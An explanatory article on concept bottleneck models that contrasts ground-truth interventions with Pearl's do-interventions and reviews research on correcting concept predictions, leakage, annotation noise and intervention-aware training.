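# Ground-Truth Interventions and Do-Interventions in Concept-Based Models

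## Concept bottleneck models and the do-operator

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that computes its answer from properties a person can name, called *concepts*. Given a photograph of a bird, the model first estimates concepts such as whether the wing is red or the beak is curved, then predicts the species from those estimates. A person can change one of the estimates and see how the answer changes. This isn't possible in an ordinary neural network, which predicts the species directly from pixels without estimating named concepts.

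Researchers call the change an *intervention*, and they use that word for two operations. In a ground-truth intervention, a person replaces the model's value for a concept with the value an annotator recorded as true for that input. In a do-intervention, a person sets the concept to a chosen value, whether or not it is true, and cuts the concept off from whatever normally determines it. Ground-truth interventions come from work on interpretable machine learning, and do-interventions come from computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

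### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named it and studied it systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though earlier systems had the same structure. A CBM consists of two functions. The *encoder* g maps an input x, such as the pixels of an image, to k concept values, ĉ = g(x). The *task predictor* f maps those values to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). (A hat marks a prediction; plain c and y are the true values.) The full model is ŷ = f(g(x)), so the input can affect the predicted label only through the k concept values, which are the bottleneck.

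Koh and colleagues built CBMs for two tasks. One model graded the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes. Training requires triples of input, annotated concepts and label, but the trained model takes only the input. They built each model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k neurons, one per concept, and adding a penalty for each neuron that departed from its annotated concept.

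They trained the encoder and the task predictor in three ways. *Independent* training fits the task predictor on the true concepts, although in use it will take predicted ones. *Sequential* training fits the encoder first and then fits the task predictor on the encoder's output. *Joint* training fits both at once, with a weight that sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to task accuracy. On the knee X-rays, the sequential and joint models had a root mean square error of 0.418 grade points, lower than the 0.441 of a standard network. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck models had higher error rates than the standard network, at 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two, compared with 17.5%.

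In the language of probability, a CBM splits one prediction into two. Write X for the input, C for the concepts and Y for the label. The chain rule always gives P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C, X) P(C | X). A CBM adds the assumption that, given the concepts, the input carries no further information about the label, so X drops out of the first factor:

P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C) P(C | X)

Here P(C | X) is the encoder and P(Y | C) is the task predictor. Summing over all combinations of concept values gives the prediction P(Y | X), though in practice most CBMs skip the sum and feed the concept values straight into f. The chapter *Concept Bottleneck Models* in the online book of the PyC project, which maintains a software library for such models, illustrates the sum with a driver at a junction who crosses if the light is green and no ambulance is coming. Suppose the encoder assigns probability 0.9 to "green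 light" and 0.2 to "ambulance", and so 0.8 to no ambulance. Only one combination leads to crossing, and its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a pedestrian is also in the road and no concept records pedestrians, the concept set is *incomplete*. The factorisation still describes the model, which uses only the concepts to predict the answer, but it doesn't describe the real junction, where the right decision also depends on the pedestrian.

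Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 relied on a further assumption, that the concepts are independent of one another given the input:

P(C | X) = P(C₁ | X) × P(C₂ | X) × … × P(Cₖ | X)

The assumption rules out any link between concepts once the photograph is fixed, so learning for certain that there is a fire doesn't change the estimate for smoke. A CBM can still give high values to both "smoke" and "fire" for a photograph of a burning house, since it computes both from the same pixels. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider the assumption unrealistic, because concepts do occur together and improving the estimate of one should improve the estimates of related concepts.

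The standard design also makes every concept a direct input to the label, with no concept feeding into another. De Felice and colleagues describe this as treating all concepts as direct causes of the label, and they warn that it can mislead. If a model derives a lung cancer diagnosis from both "smoking" and "cough", a reader might infer that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. Koh and colleagues did not claim that every concept causes the label. In their example, knee swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, and a CBM can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade. The arrows from concepts to label in a CBM show how the model computes its prediction, and whether they also represent causation depends on which concepts the designer picked.

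### How a model stores a concept

The concept "the wing is red" is either true or false, but a network rarely stores it as a binary value. The representation determines what a person overwrites when they change the concept.

A *hard* concept is 0 or 1, which the encoder gets by applying a threshold to a score. A *soft* concept is a probability between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.9 for the concept "red" means "probably red". The network computes this probability by applying the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) to an unbounded number ℓ, called the *logit*. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9.

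Some CBMs skip the sigmoid and pass concept logits directly to the task predictor. Koh and colleagues did this in their sequential and joint bird models. Their joint model had a task error of 19.9% with logits and 22.4% with probabilities, and they suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder. However, logits are more awkward to edit. With a hard or soft concept, a person who wants "true" writes 1, but no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false".

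An *embedding* replaces the single number with a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, had their network compute two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "true" and c⁻ for "false", together with a probability p that the concept holds. The task predictor takes the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). A person who sets p to 1 changes the mixture to (2, 0). But the network computes both vectors from the input, so the vector for "red wing, true" differs from one photograph to the next. Even after the edit, the task predictor receives more information than the fact that the wing is red.

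Embedding vectors carry more information than single numbers. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) says that embeddings give higher task accuracy but lack clear semantics. The problem with this extra information is called *leakage*, meaning that a concept's representation contains task information beyond what the concept itself conveys. Soft concepts can leak too, because training can make the difference between wing-colour scores of 0.62 and 0.71 encode something unrelated to wing colour. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that soft-concept models are more prone to leakage when the concept set is incomplete. This makes sense, because the model has to get the missing information through the bottleneck to use it.

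### Structural causal models

Nothing so far requires a theory of causation. A do-intervention does, and the usual one is the *structural causal model* (SCM), on which Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, bases a general account of causal inference. An SCM has four ingredients:

- the variables of interest, V₁, …, Vₙ;
- a *background term* Uᵢ for each variable, standing for every influence on it that the model leaves out;
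- an equation for each variable, Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ (the "parents" of Vᵢ) are its direct causes among the other variables;
- a probability distribution over the background terms.

The sign := means that each line is an assignment from right to left, which cannot be rearranged like an ordinary equation (Beretta, 2026, *Towards Realistic Models of Change*). Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*, which usually contains no loops.

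Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, use a garden sprinkler as their example. A timer controls the sprinkler, rain switches it off, and either rain or the sprinkler wets the ground. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", one can write this as an SCM:

- Rain := U_R
- Timer := U_T
- Sprinkler := Timer × (1 − Rain)
- Wet := max(Sprinkler, Rain)

Suppose, for illustration, that it rains on 30% of days and the timer is on for half of all days, regardless of the weather. The graph has arrows from Timer and Rain to Sprinkler, and from Sprinkler and Rain to Wet.

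### Seeing and doing

Suppose someone looks out and sees that the sprinkler is off. How likely is it that the ground is wet? This calls for *conditioning*, written P(Y | C = c): keep the cases in which C has the value c, discard the rest, and look at Y among those that remain. The sprinkler is off on all rainy days (30%) and on the dry days when the timer is off (35%). The ground is wet on the rainy ones only, so

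P(Wet = 1 | Sprinkler = 0) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

Seeing the sprinkler off is evidence of rain, and the evidence travels backwards along the arrow from Rain to Sprinkler.

Now suppose someone walks out and turns the sprinkler off by hand. The operation do(C = c) replaces the equation for C with the constant c and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, it deletes the arrows into C and keeps the arrows out of it. Here the third line becomes Sprinkler := 0, and neither the timer nor the rain has any further say in the matter. Turning a tap does not change the weather, so rain keeps its 30%, and

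P(Wet = 1 | do(Sprinkler = 0)) = 0.30

The same thing is visible in the probabilities. If the background terms are independent, the joint distribution of an SCM is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(Rain) P(Timer) P(Sprinkler | Rain, Timer) P(Wet | Sprinkler, Rain)

The do-operation removes the factor for Sprinkler, sets Sprinkler to 0 in the remaining factors, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Conditioning keeps all four factors and rescales, which changes the estimate for rain. Komnick and colleagues warn strongly against confusing the two. They coincide when Y does not influence C and nothing that influences C also affects Y by a route that bypasses C. The sprinkler example fails the second condition because rain influences the sprinkler and also affects Y by another route.

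The 30% depended on knowing which way the causal arrows point, and data alone may not settle that. Beretta shows that for any two correlated variables X and Y, a model in which X drives Y and another in which Y drives X can have exactly the same joint distribution. More observations cannot distinguish the two models, so one needs an experiment or an assumption from outside the data.

### Three kinds of question

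Pearl sorts questions by what it takes to answer them. *Observational* questions are about what seeing one thing implies about another. His table, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives the example of what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. *Interventional* questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?" *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened had things gone differently. *The Ladder of Causation*, a textbook section adapted from Pearl, gives the example of a smoker who wonders, "If I had quit smoking a year ago, would I be healthier today?" According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

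The demands rise from one kind to the next. For an observational question the joint distribution is enough. An interventional question generally needs the causal graph as well, and a counterfactual one needs the equations themselves, because it concerns one particular case with its own particular background terms. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) sets out the calculation in the three steps that have become standard:

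1. *Abduction*: infer the background terms from what actually happened.
2. *Action*: replace the equation of the variable in question with the chosen value, as in any do-operation.
3. *Prediction*: run the altered equations with the inferred background terms.

For a day when the sprinkler ran and the ground was wet, we can ask whether the ground would still have been wet if someone had turned the sprinkler off. The sprinkler runs only when the timer is on and there is no rain, so U_T = 1 and U_R = 0. Replacing the sprinkler's equation with 0 gives Wet = max(0, 0) = 0, so the ground would certainly have been dry. The probability of wet ground with the sprinkler off is 46% if we see it off, 30% if we turn it off on a day we know nothing else about, and 0% for this day. Often the evidence does not determine the background terms exactly, and abduction then yields a probability distribution over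 them.

A CBM learns both of its factors from recorded examples. De Felice and colleagues therefore call it a purely *associative* model, because it captures the correlations in its training data but not the mechanisms behind them. On Pearl's scale, such a model answers observational questions. Yet people value CBMs because they allow interventions.

### One keystroke, two meanings

A radiologist might use a CBM to grade a knee X-ray. If the model's value for "bone spur" is 0 and she changes it to 1, the task predictor recomputes the grade, which goes up.

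She may have made the change because the image shows a bone spur that the encoder missed. Her edit then corrects an error, and the 1 is a fact about this patient. It is also evidence about the rest of the knee, because a knee with a bone spur is more likely to have a narrowed joint space, and an encoder that missed the spur may have missed that too. Or she may agree that there is no spur and want to know how much the grade depends on it. In that case she is only supposing that the value is 1, so it is not evidence about the rest of the knee.

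Koh and colleagues describe both uses, correcting a mistaken concept and probing what the model would have predicted with a different one. They specify that the edit changes a predicted value inside the model, not the knee. In a standard CBM, both uses involve the same operation, which changes one entry of ĉ from 0 to 1, leaves the others unchanged, and uses f to compute a new answer. When is that answer right for both of the radiologist's questions, and how can she tell when it is right for only one or neither?

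## Ground-truth interventions: replacing a prediction with the annotated value

When the radiologist marks a bone spur that the encoder missed, she carries out a ground-truth intervention. She may replace several predicted values with true ones before the task predictor runs again on the edited list. The intervention does not retrain the model or rerun the encoder.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write the replacement with a *mask* μ, a list of zeros and ones in which μᵢ = 1 marks a concept to correct. In a standard CBM, the edited value of concept i is

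c̃ᵢ = μᵢcᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)ĉᵢ

so a marked concept takes its true value cᵢ and an unmarked one keeps its prediction ĉᵢ.

Suppose a bird model has the concepts "red wing", "curved beak" and "striped breast" and predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 for them. Its task predictor computes the score 2c₁ + 3c₂ + c₃ − 3 and applies the sigmoid function to get the probability of one species. The predicted concepts give a score of 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 3 = 0, or a probability of 50%. A birdwatcher can see that the beak is curved, so she uses the mask (0, 1, 0). The edited list is (0.9, 1, 0.6), which raises the score to 2.4 and the probability to about 92%. The wing and breast values don't change, although some newer models would adjust those too.

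The 2023 paper warns that this operation shares only a name with interventions in causal models. It compares the operation to *active feature acquisition*, in which a system can request the true values of a few inputs from an expert. That comparison seems better, because the birdwatcher supplies a measurement without changing the bird.

### Writing the true value into the model

For hard or soft concepts, the corrected value is 0 or 1. The knee concepts are graded, so Koh and colleagues used the annotated grade. For logits, the effect of their percentile rule (the 95th for "true", the 5th for "false") depends on how common the concept is. They kept only bird attributes that at least 10 of the 200 species have, so the rarest appear in roughly 5% of photographs. Even if the encoder ranked the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile for such an attribute would lie at the border between birds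 that have it and birds that don't, so a correction to "true" would insert a borderline value. Koh and colleagues called the rule ad hoc and suspected that it weakened their corrections. Corrections did work better when the task predictor took probabilities instead of logits.

In a concept embedding model, the mask formula applies to p, the probability that mixes the two learned vectors c⁺ and c⁻, so a correction replaces the mixture with either c⁺ or c⁻ alone. A standard CBM is the special case where c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0.

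*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a positive offset to the value of each concept that the annotations mark as present, rather than setting it to a fixed "true" value as some other recent designs do. Concepts marked as absent get no offset. The model then rescales all the concept values and classifies again.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one correction. Many of the 112 bird attributes describe the same body part, such as "the wing is red" and "the wing is black". Koh and colleagues assumed that a person asked about the wing would name its colour, so they corrected all the wing-colour attributes together. There are 28 such groups, and most later work on the bird photographs counts correcting a whole group as one correction.

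### Scoring a correction

Koh and colleagues did not ask radiologists or birdwatchers to correct their models. They simulated the expert with an *oracle*, a program that looks up the annotated value of a concept in the dataset, and later experiments have mostly done the same. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit of intervention as the improvement in expected performance when a user may correct at most b concepts per input. If performance means accuracy, this is

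benefit(b) = P(f(c̃) = y) − P(f(ĉ) = y), with at most b ones in the mask

The true concepts in c̃ and the label y both come from the dataset. A correction succeeds if it makes the model's predicted label match y.

This calculation doesn't depend on causal relationships. Correcting the model's estimate of knee swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate even if swelling only accompanies arthritis. The score also assumes that the expert never makes mistakes, which is why Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic.

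Researchers usually plot accuracy against the number of corrected concepts or groups. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) condenses this curve into one number by averaging accuracy over all the numbers of corrected groups. A model can score well because its accuracy rises early or because it was high to begin with.

### The first experiments

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in a validation set, ranked them by how much the grading improved, and followed that order for every test X-ray. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 grade points to about 0.3. Most of the annotated concept values came from a single radiologist, whereas two had read each X-ray for the overall grade, with a third settling some of their disagreements. The result therefore suggests that one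 radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

For the birds, they corrected groups of attributes in random order. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many of the randomly chosen attributes were irrelevant to the photograph.

Without corrections, the independent knee model had a slightly higher error than the models from the other two training schemes (0.435 against 0.418), but with all ten concepts corrected, it had the lowest. A full correction gives its task predictor the kind of input it trained on. The other two task predictors trained on the encoder's output, so a corrected list is unfamiliar input for them.

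Koh and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on concepts and labels is not enough to tell how well it will respond to corrections. They replaced the knee model's task predictor, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer. The independent and sequential models used the same encoder with either predictor, so concept errors were identical, and task errors before correction were similar. Corrections nevertheless helped the linear version less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Their joint model with very little weight on concept accuracy got slightly worse when they corrected it.

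In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a hybrid design that places unlabelled neurons beside the concept neurons. Its concept accuracy was similar to that of the other models and its task accuracy was high, but correcting its concepts had little effect on its answers. The task predictor could presumably rely on the unlabelled neurons, which the corrections did not change.

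### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is limited, so the order of corrections matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared choosing concepts at random with several scoring rules in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. The table applies four of the rules to the three-concept bird example above, assuming that all three concepts are in fact true.

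| Rule | Ranks concepts by | Wing, beak, breast | Corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | closeness of the predicted probability to 0.5 | distances 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | breast |
| Contribution | predicted value times its effect on the score | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 | wing |
| Expected change | average shift in the output over both possible values | 0.033, 0.116, 0.029 | beak |
| Largest error | gap between predicted and true value | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 | beak |

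The expected-change rule requires the most computation. For each concept, it computes the model's output with the concept set to 0 and again with it set to 1, then measures how much each output differs from the current one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. It averages the two divergences, weighting them by the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1. The beak comes first because correcting its prediction would change the output a lot, even though that prediction is unlikely to be wrong. The largest-error rule needs the true values in advance, so it can only serve as a benchmark.

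On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the task error, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. The advantage was smaller when they corrected concepts in groups, where random choice needed 11 of the 28 groups and the uncertainty rule needed 7. Seven groups contain about 28 concepts, at roughly four per group. Correcting them is more work than correcting 12 individual concepts if a person has to enter each value separately, but less if the person can judge all the concepts in a group, such as those describing the wing, at a glance.

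No rule was best on every dataset. Expected change did best on SkinCon, a set of annotated skin-disease images, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on the bird data. It also requires 2k + 2 runs of the task predictor for k concepts, or 226 for the bird model. Shin and colleagues calculated that random choice could do better if computing were expensive and experts cheap, though they regard this as hypothetical. They found a further saving from pooling the budget across a batch of images, so that hard images get more corrections than easy ones.

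The data limit how much corrections can help, whatever their order. With every concept corrected, the task error fell to zero on the birds but stayed at around 29% on SkinCon. The zero is less impressive because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attribute values by majority vote, and Shin and colleagues kept this practice, so a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. Shin and colleagues also studied these limits in a controlled setting with synthetic data. When they hid half of the relevant concepts from the model, an error of about 13% remained after all the available corrections. Halving the error took 2 corrections with moderate input noise and 17 with extreme noise.

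The effect of an intervention also depends on which concepts the designer chooses. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains game-playing systems that choose actions from concepts, and measures success by the reward they collect instead of a recorded label. Its method selects concepts that help determine the best action. After corrections to a random subset of these concepts, the reward was 87% higher than with any alternative selection in MiniGrid, a family of grid-world puzzles, but only 0.5% higher in the video game Boxing.

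### Training a model for corrections

Standard sequential and joint training of a CBM does not include corrected concepts, although users will later expect the model to make good use of them. Concept embedding models were introduced with a simple remedy, *RandInt*, which replaces each concept's predicted probability with the annotated value during training, independently and with probability 0.25. If the concept is true, the replacement sets p to 1, so the task error adjusts only the vector c⁺, not c⁻. These models responded much better to corrections when trained with RandInt than without it, but RandInt did not help the other designs that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried.

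*Learning to Receive Help* identifies two weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong answer equally after one correction and after twenty, so the model has no particular incentive to improve as it gets more help. It also treats all concepts as equally likely targets. The paper's own model, the *intervention-aware concept embedding model* (IntCEM), rehearses whole sequences of corrections. Each training step runs as follows:

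1. Mark each concept as already corrected with probability 0.25.
2. Draw a number T of further corrections, with an upper limit that varies between 2 and 6 in the course of training.
3. Feed the current concepts and mask to a *policy*, a small network that outputs a probability for each concept to come next. Sample one, correct it and repeat until T corrections are done.
4. Compute the task error before and after the sequence, and count the later error γᵀ times as heavily, with γ = 1.1.

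The error after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as the initial error. The policy learns by imitating *Skyline*, a procedure that uses the true concepts and the true label to find the single correction that most raises the probability of the right answer. The trained policy doesn't need Skyline, which is unavailable once the model is in use. Because the mask formula is ordinary arithmetic in μ, the training algorithm can also compute how the task error would change with a different choice of concept and adjust the policy accordingly.

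Without corrections, an IntCEM identified 78.0% of the birds, against 79.0% for a concept embedding model. With about a quarter of the concepts corrected at random, its accuracy on birds and on a set of celebrity faces rose by around 10%, and it was more accurate than every other model tested. After many corrections, an IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts was more accurate than a concept embedding model with concepts chosen by Skyline, so rehearsing corrections can improve accuracy more than choosing perfectly which concepts to correct. The learned policy also helped, since a version that rehearsed random sequences was less accurate. However, an IntCEM responds more strongly to any edit, including a malicious one.

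Later methods get similar results more simply. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) skips the learned policy. For each training example, it corrects a random set of concepts several times over and averages the resulting errors. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) introduce MixCEM, which avoids sampling sequences at all. It gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors that are the same for every input, plus an adjustment computed from the input. At each training step, an extra term penalises wrong answers when the task predictor has only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concepts. This in effect simulates an expert correcting every concept. On clean images, MixCEM matched or beat IntCEM under random corrections.

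### Results from 2025 and 2026

Corrections still raise accuracy in current models, and on much larger tasks than the first ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a rise from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. These gains are net of new errors. On the birds, the edits fixed 60.67% of the wrong answers (about 827 of the 5,794 test photographs) but made 9.92% of the right ones wrong (about 439).

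How much a model gains from corrected concepts depends on how much its answers rely on them. Galliamov and colleagues add a training penalty that discourages concept values from carrying extra information about the input. On the bird dataset, this raised a jointly trained soft-concept model's average accuracy over the correction curve from 54.4 to 65.6. Accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group in the penalised models but dipped midway in those without the penalty. When the researchers replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, the averages fell to 32.1 without the penalty and 30.5 with it, so the advantage depends on meaningful concepts. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models whose bottleneck was harder to bypass gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones, though the paper notes that a larger bottleneck could also explain this.

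Designers often let extra information bypass the concepts to make up for an incomplete concept set. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes this approach and still finds that corrections improve accuracy on bird and animal photographs. With noisy images, however, the extra information hurts accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues corrupted test images with random black and white specks and then corrected every concept. A standard CBM was then as accurate as on clean images, because its task predictor receives the same zeros and ones after a full correction. A concept embedding model stayed well below its clean-image accuracy, because it computes even the corrected vectors from the noisy pixels. MixCEM, which relies less on the input-dependent adjustment when its concept predictions are uncertain, beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on noisy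 animal photographs with few annotated concepts.

The oracle in some recent tests uses more than the concept annotations. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) takes only images that the model got wrong, corrects one concept at a time and stops when the prediction matches the recorded label. The number of corrections is a fair way to compare rules for choosing the next concept, and rules that took account of the current predictions needed fewer than a fixed ranking by importance. But a real user, who doesn't have the label, would not know when to stop. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and the test inserts the top-ranked concept of the image's true class without checking whether it is visible in the image. Accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for instance from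 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs. This gain shows that the classifier responds to a strong hint about the class, which is a weaker result than an improvement from correcting what the model misread.

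## What a ground-truth intervention assumes

A radiologist who corrects a missed bone spur expects the model's grade to become more accurate. For that to happen, the value she enters has to be correct for that knee, and the task predictor has to use it as information about bone spurs. The concepts also have to cover everything the grade depends on, unless the model stores the rest somewhere that her edit doesn't change. The edited set of concept values has to resemble the sets that the task predictor was trained on.

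A ground-truth intervention does not require a causal graph. Its assumptions concern annotations, training data and the inner workings of the model. Each assumption can fail, and researchers have measured the effects.

### The annotation is true of this input

People annotated each photograph in the bird dataset separately, but their labels are noisy, so researchers usually replace them with the majority vote for the species. The recorded value then describes the species and may be wrong for the bird in the picture.

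Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a minority have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on these labels classified the white birds correctly when it wrongly predicted black underparts, and could get the species wrong when it predicted the colour in the photograph. Correcting the concept therefore helped only if it was changed to black, which is false for these birds. A simulated expert makes this change because it looks up the voted value, but a birdwatcher who enters the colour she sees may make the species prediction worse. Similarly, if most physicians in a dataset are white, a model that predicts occupation from race and other concepts might classify an Asian physician correctly only when it predicts that he is white.

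*Measuring What Matters* tests a CBM on 25 of the bird species, using the original annotations of each photograph. Correcting every concept raised the model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. Shin and colleagues had reached zero error on all 200 species with voted labels. The two experiments differ in other ways, and the 70.6% comes from a single training run, but the gap suggests that the perfect score depends heavily on the voting.

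A common practice is to enter 0 for attributes that are not visible in the photograph. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs where the encoder had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the task error kept rising as they intervened on more concepts, to more than seven times its starting level. A black tern whose wings are outside the frame still has black wings, but the task predictor receives a 0, which means they are some other colour. A yes-or-no concept has no value for "can't tell", so it is safer to leave the encoder's estimate in place.

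Experts also make mistakes. To study this under controlled conditions, *Measuring What Matters* provides a synthetic benchmark of robot drawings. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent", and a known formula gives the probability of each type from body parts such as the head, feet and knees. Researchers can therefore trace a failure to a particular concept. The models receive images of only 32 × 32 pixels, in which the encoder detects knees no better than chance.

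A CBM with seven concepts from the formula classified 84.5% of the robots correctly without corrections. The researchers then corrected its most influential concepts using three sources: the true values, a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model given a larger version of the image.

| Source of the corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
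|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% accurate | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With the fallible expert, accuracy peaks at one correction. The expert is right 80% of the time, so their answers improve only on concepts that the encoder gets right less often than that. Knees are one such concept and there are probably few others, so further corrections mostly replace good predictions with worse ones.

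The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections slightly lowered the CBM's accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it too was at chance. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers on knees alone, the language model's single corrections brought the CBM to 88.5% and the expert's to 84.0%, almost exactly reversing their results. An expert's usefulness therefore depends on accuracy on the concepts the encoder gets wrong, and average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Real experts may resemble the language model more than they resemble the simulated expert, since a feature that is hard for the encoder to make out is often hard for a person too.

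### The task predictor reads the concept as people do

Suppose two bird species both have red wings and don't differ in any other concept. During training, the encoder can learn to give "red wing" a score of 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, while the task predictor learns to put the boundary at 0.8. Both scores mean "red" to a person, but the difference between them identifies the species. If a birdwatcher sees a bird with a score of 0.7, agrees that its wing is red and enters 1, her entry is correct, but it overwrites the only information that distinguished the two species, and the model switches to the wrong one.

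This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a precise definition using *mutual information*. I(A; B) measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. Writing Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of concept i and Cᵢ for its true value, *task leakage* means

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

so the representation is more informative about the label than the concept itself is. In *inter-concept leakage*, the representation is more informative about another concept than the true value would be: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

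*Measuring What Matters* separates the effect of overwriting from the effect of the new value by repeating each intervention with the model's own answer, rounded to "true" or "false". In the bird example, the 0.7 would become 1. If accuracy falls, the loss must come from the overwriting, because the intervention adds no new information about the concept. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the procedure selected for correction.

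| Model and concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts from the formula | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, concepts from the formula | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| CBM, concepts labelled by software | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CBM, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

In the first row, the task predictor apparently already receives zeros and ones, so overwriting them loses nothing. The concept embedding model loses a lot from the overwriting, but gains more from the true values. In the last two rows, the concepts were labelled by software that matches images to phrases, which saves the cost of human annotation. These models did no better with true values than with their own predictions. Over the whole test set, correcting every software-labelled concept reduced the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, not much above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

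The same contrast appears with real images. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, correcting all the concepts raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A version with automatically labelled concepts started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On the 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the automatic version's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. Shin and colleagues had seen something similar on the SkinCon skin-disease images, where corrections raised the error of models with sequential or joint training, whatever rule was used to choose the concepts. They suspected leakage combined with too few concepts.

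A task predictor can also make too little use of a concept. Designers sometimes constrain its weights to agree with expert knowledge, such as by requiring that a symptom never lowers the predicted risk. The robot formula gives knees a negative weight, but *Measuring What Matters* gives the hypothetical case of a designer who requires a weight of at least zero. Training then sets the weight to exactly zero. The constrained model was more accurate before corrections because it ignored the unreliable knee detector, so a designer who checked only that accuracy would have approved the constraint. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

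In the *probabilistic CBM*, which represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors, some corrections barely change the prediction. A correction replaces the concept's vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise a concept, they end up nearly identical. In a variant of the benchmark where 87.5% of robots are Glorps, this model classified every robot as a Glorp. One true correction per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%, but raised the standard CBM's from 83.9% to 95.2%.

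The benchmark's other task is checking Sudoku boards, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold, so a person can reject it after finding one broken row. A standard CBM's task predictor, here a logistic regression, adds up a weight for each concept, so a board that breaks one rule can get a score close to that of a valid board. The researchers let the models refer uncertain boards to a human and required 99% accuracy on the rest. Even after the human had verified all 27 concepts, three of the four designs still gave no prediction for 38% to 49% of the boards they had referred.

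### Nothing is missing, or the model stores it elsewhere

A complete concept set has two common definitions. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set complete if I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that the input adds almost no information about the label once we know the concepts. The other definition requires H(Y | C) = 0, where H(Y | C) is the conditional *entropy*, the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the concepts. This is stricter because random noise in the labels also makes a set incomplete, even though no concept could remove that noise.

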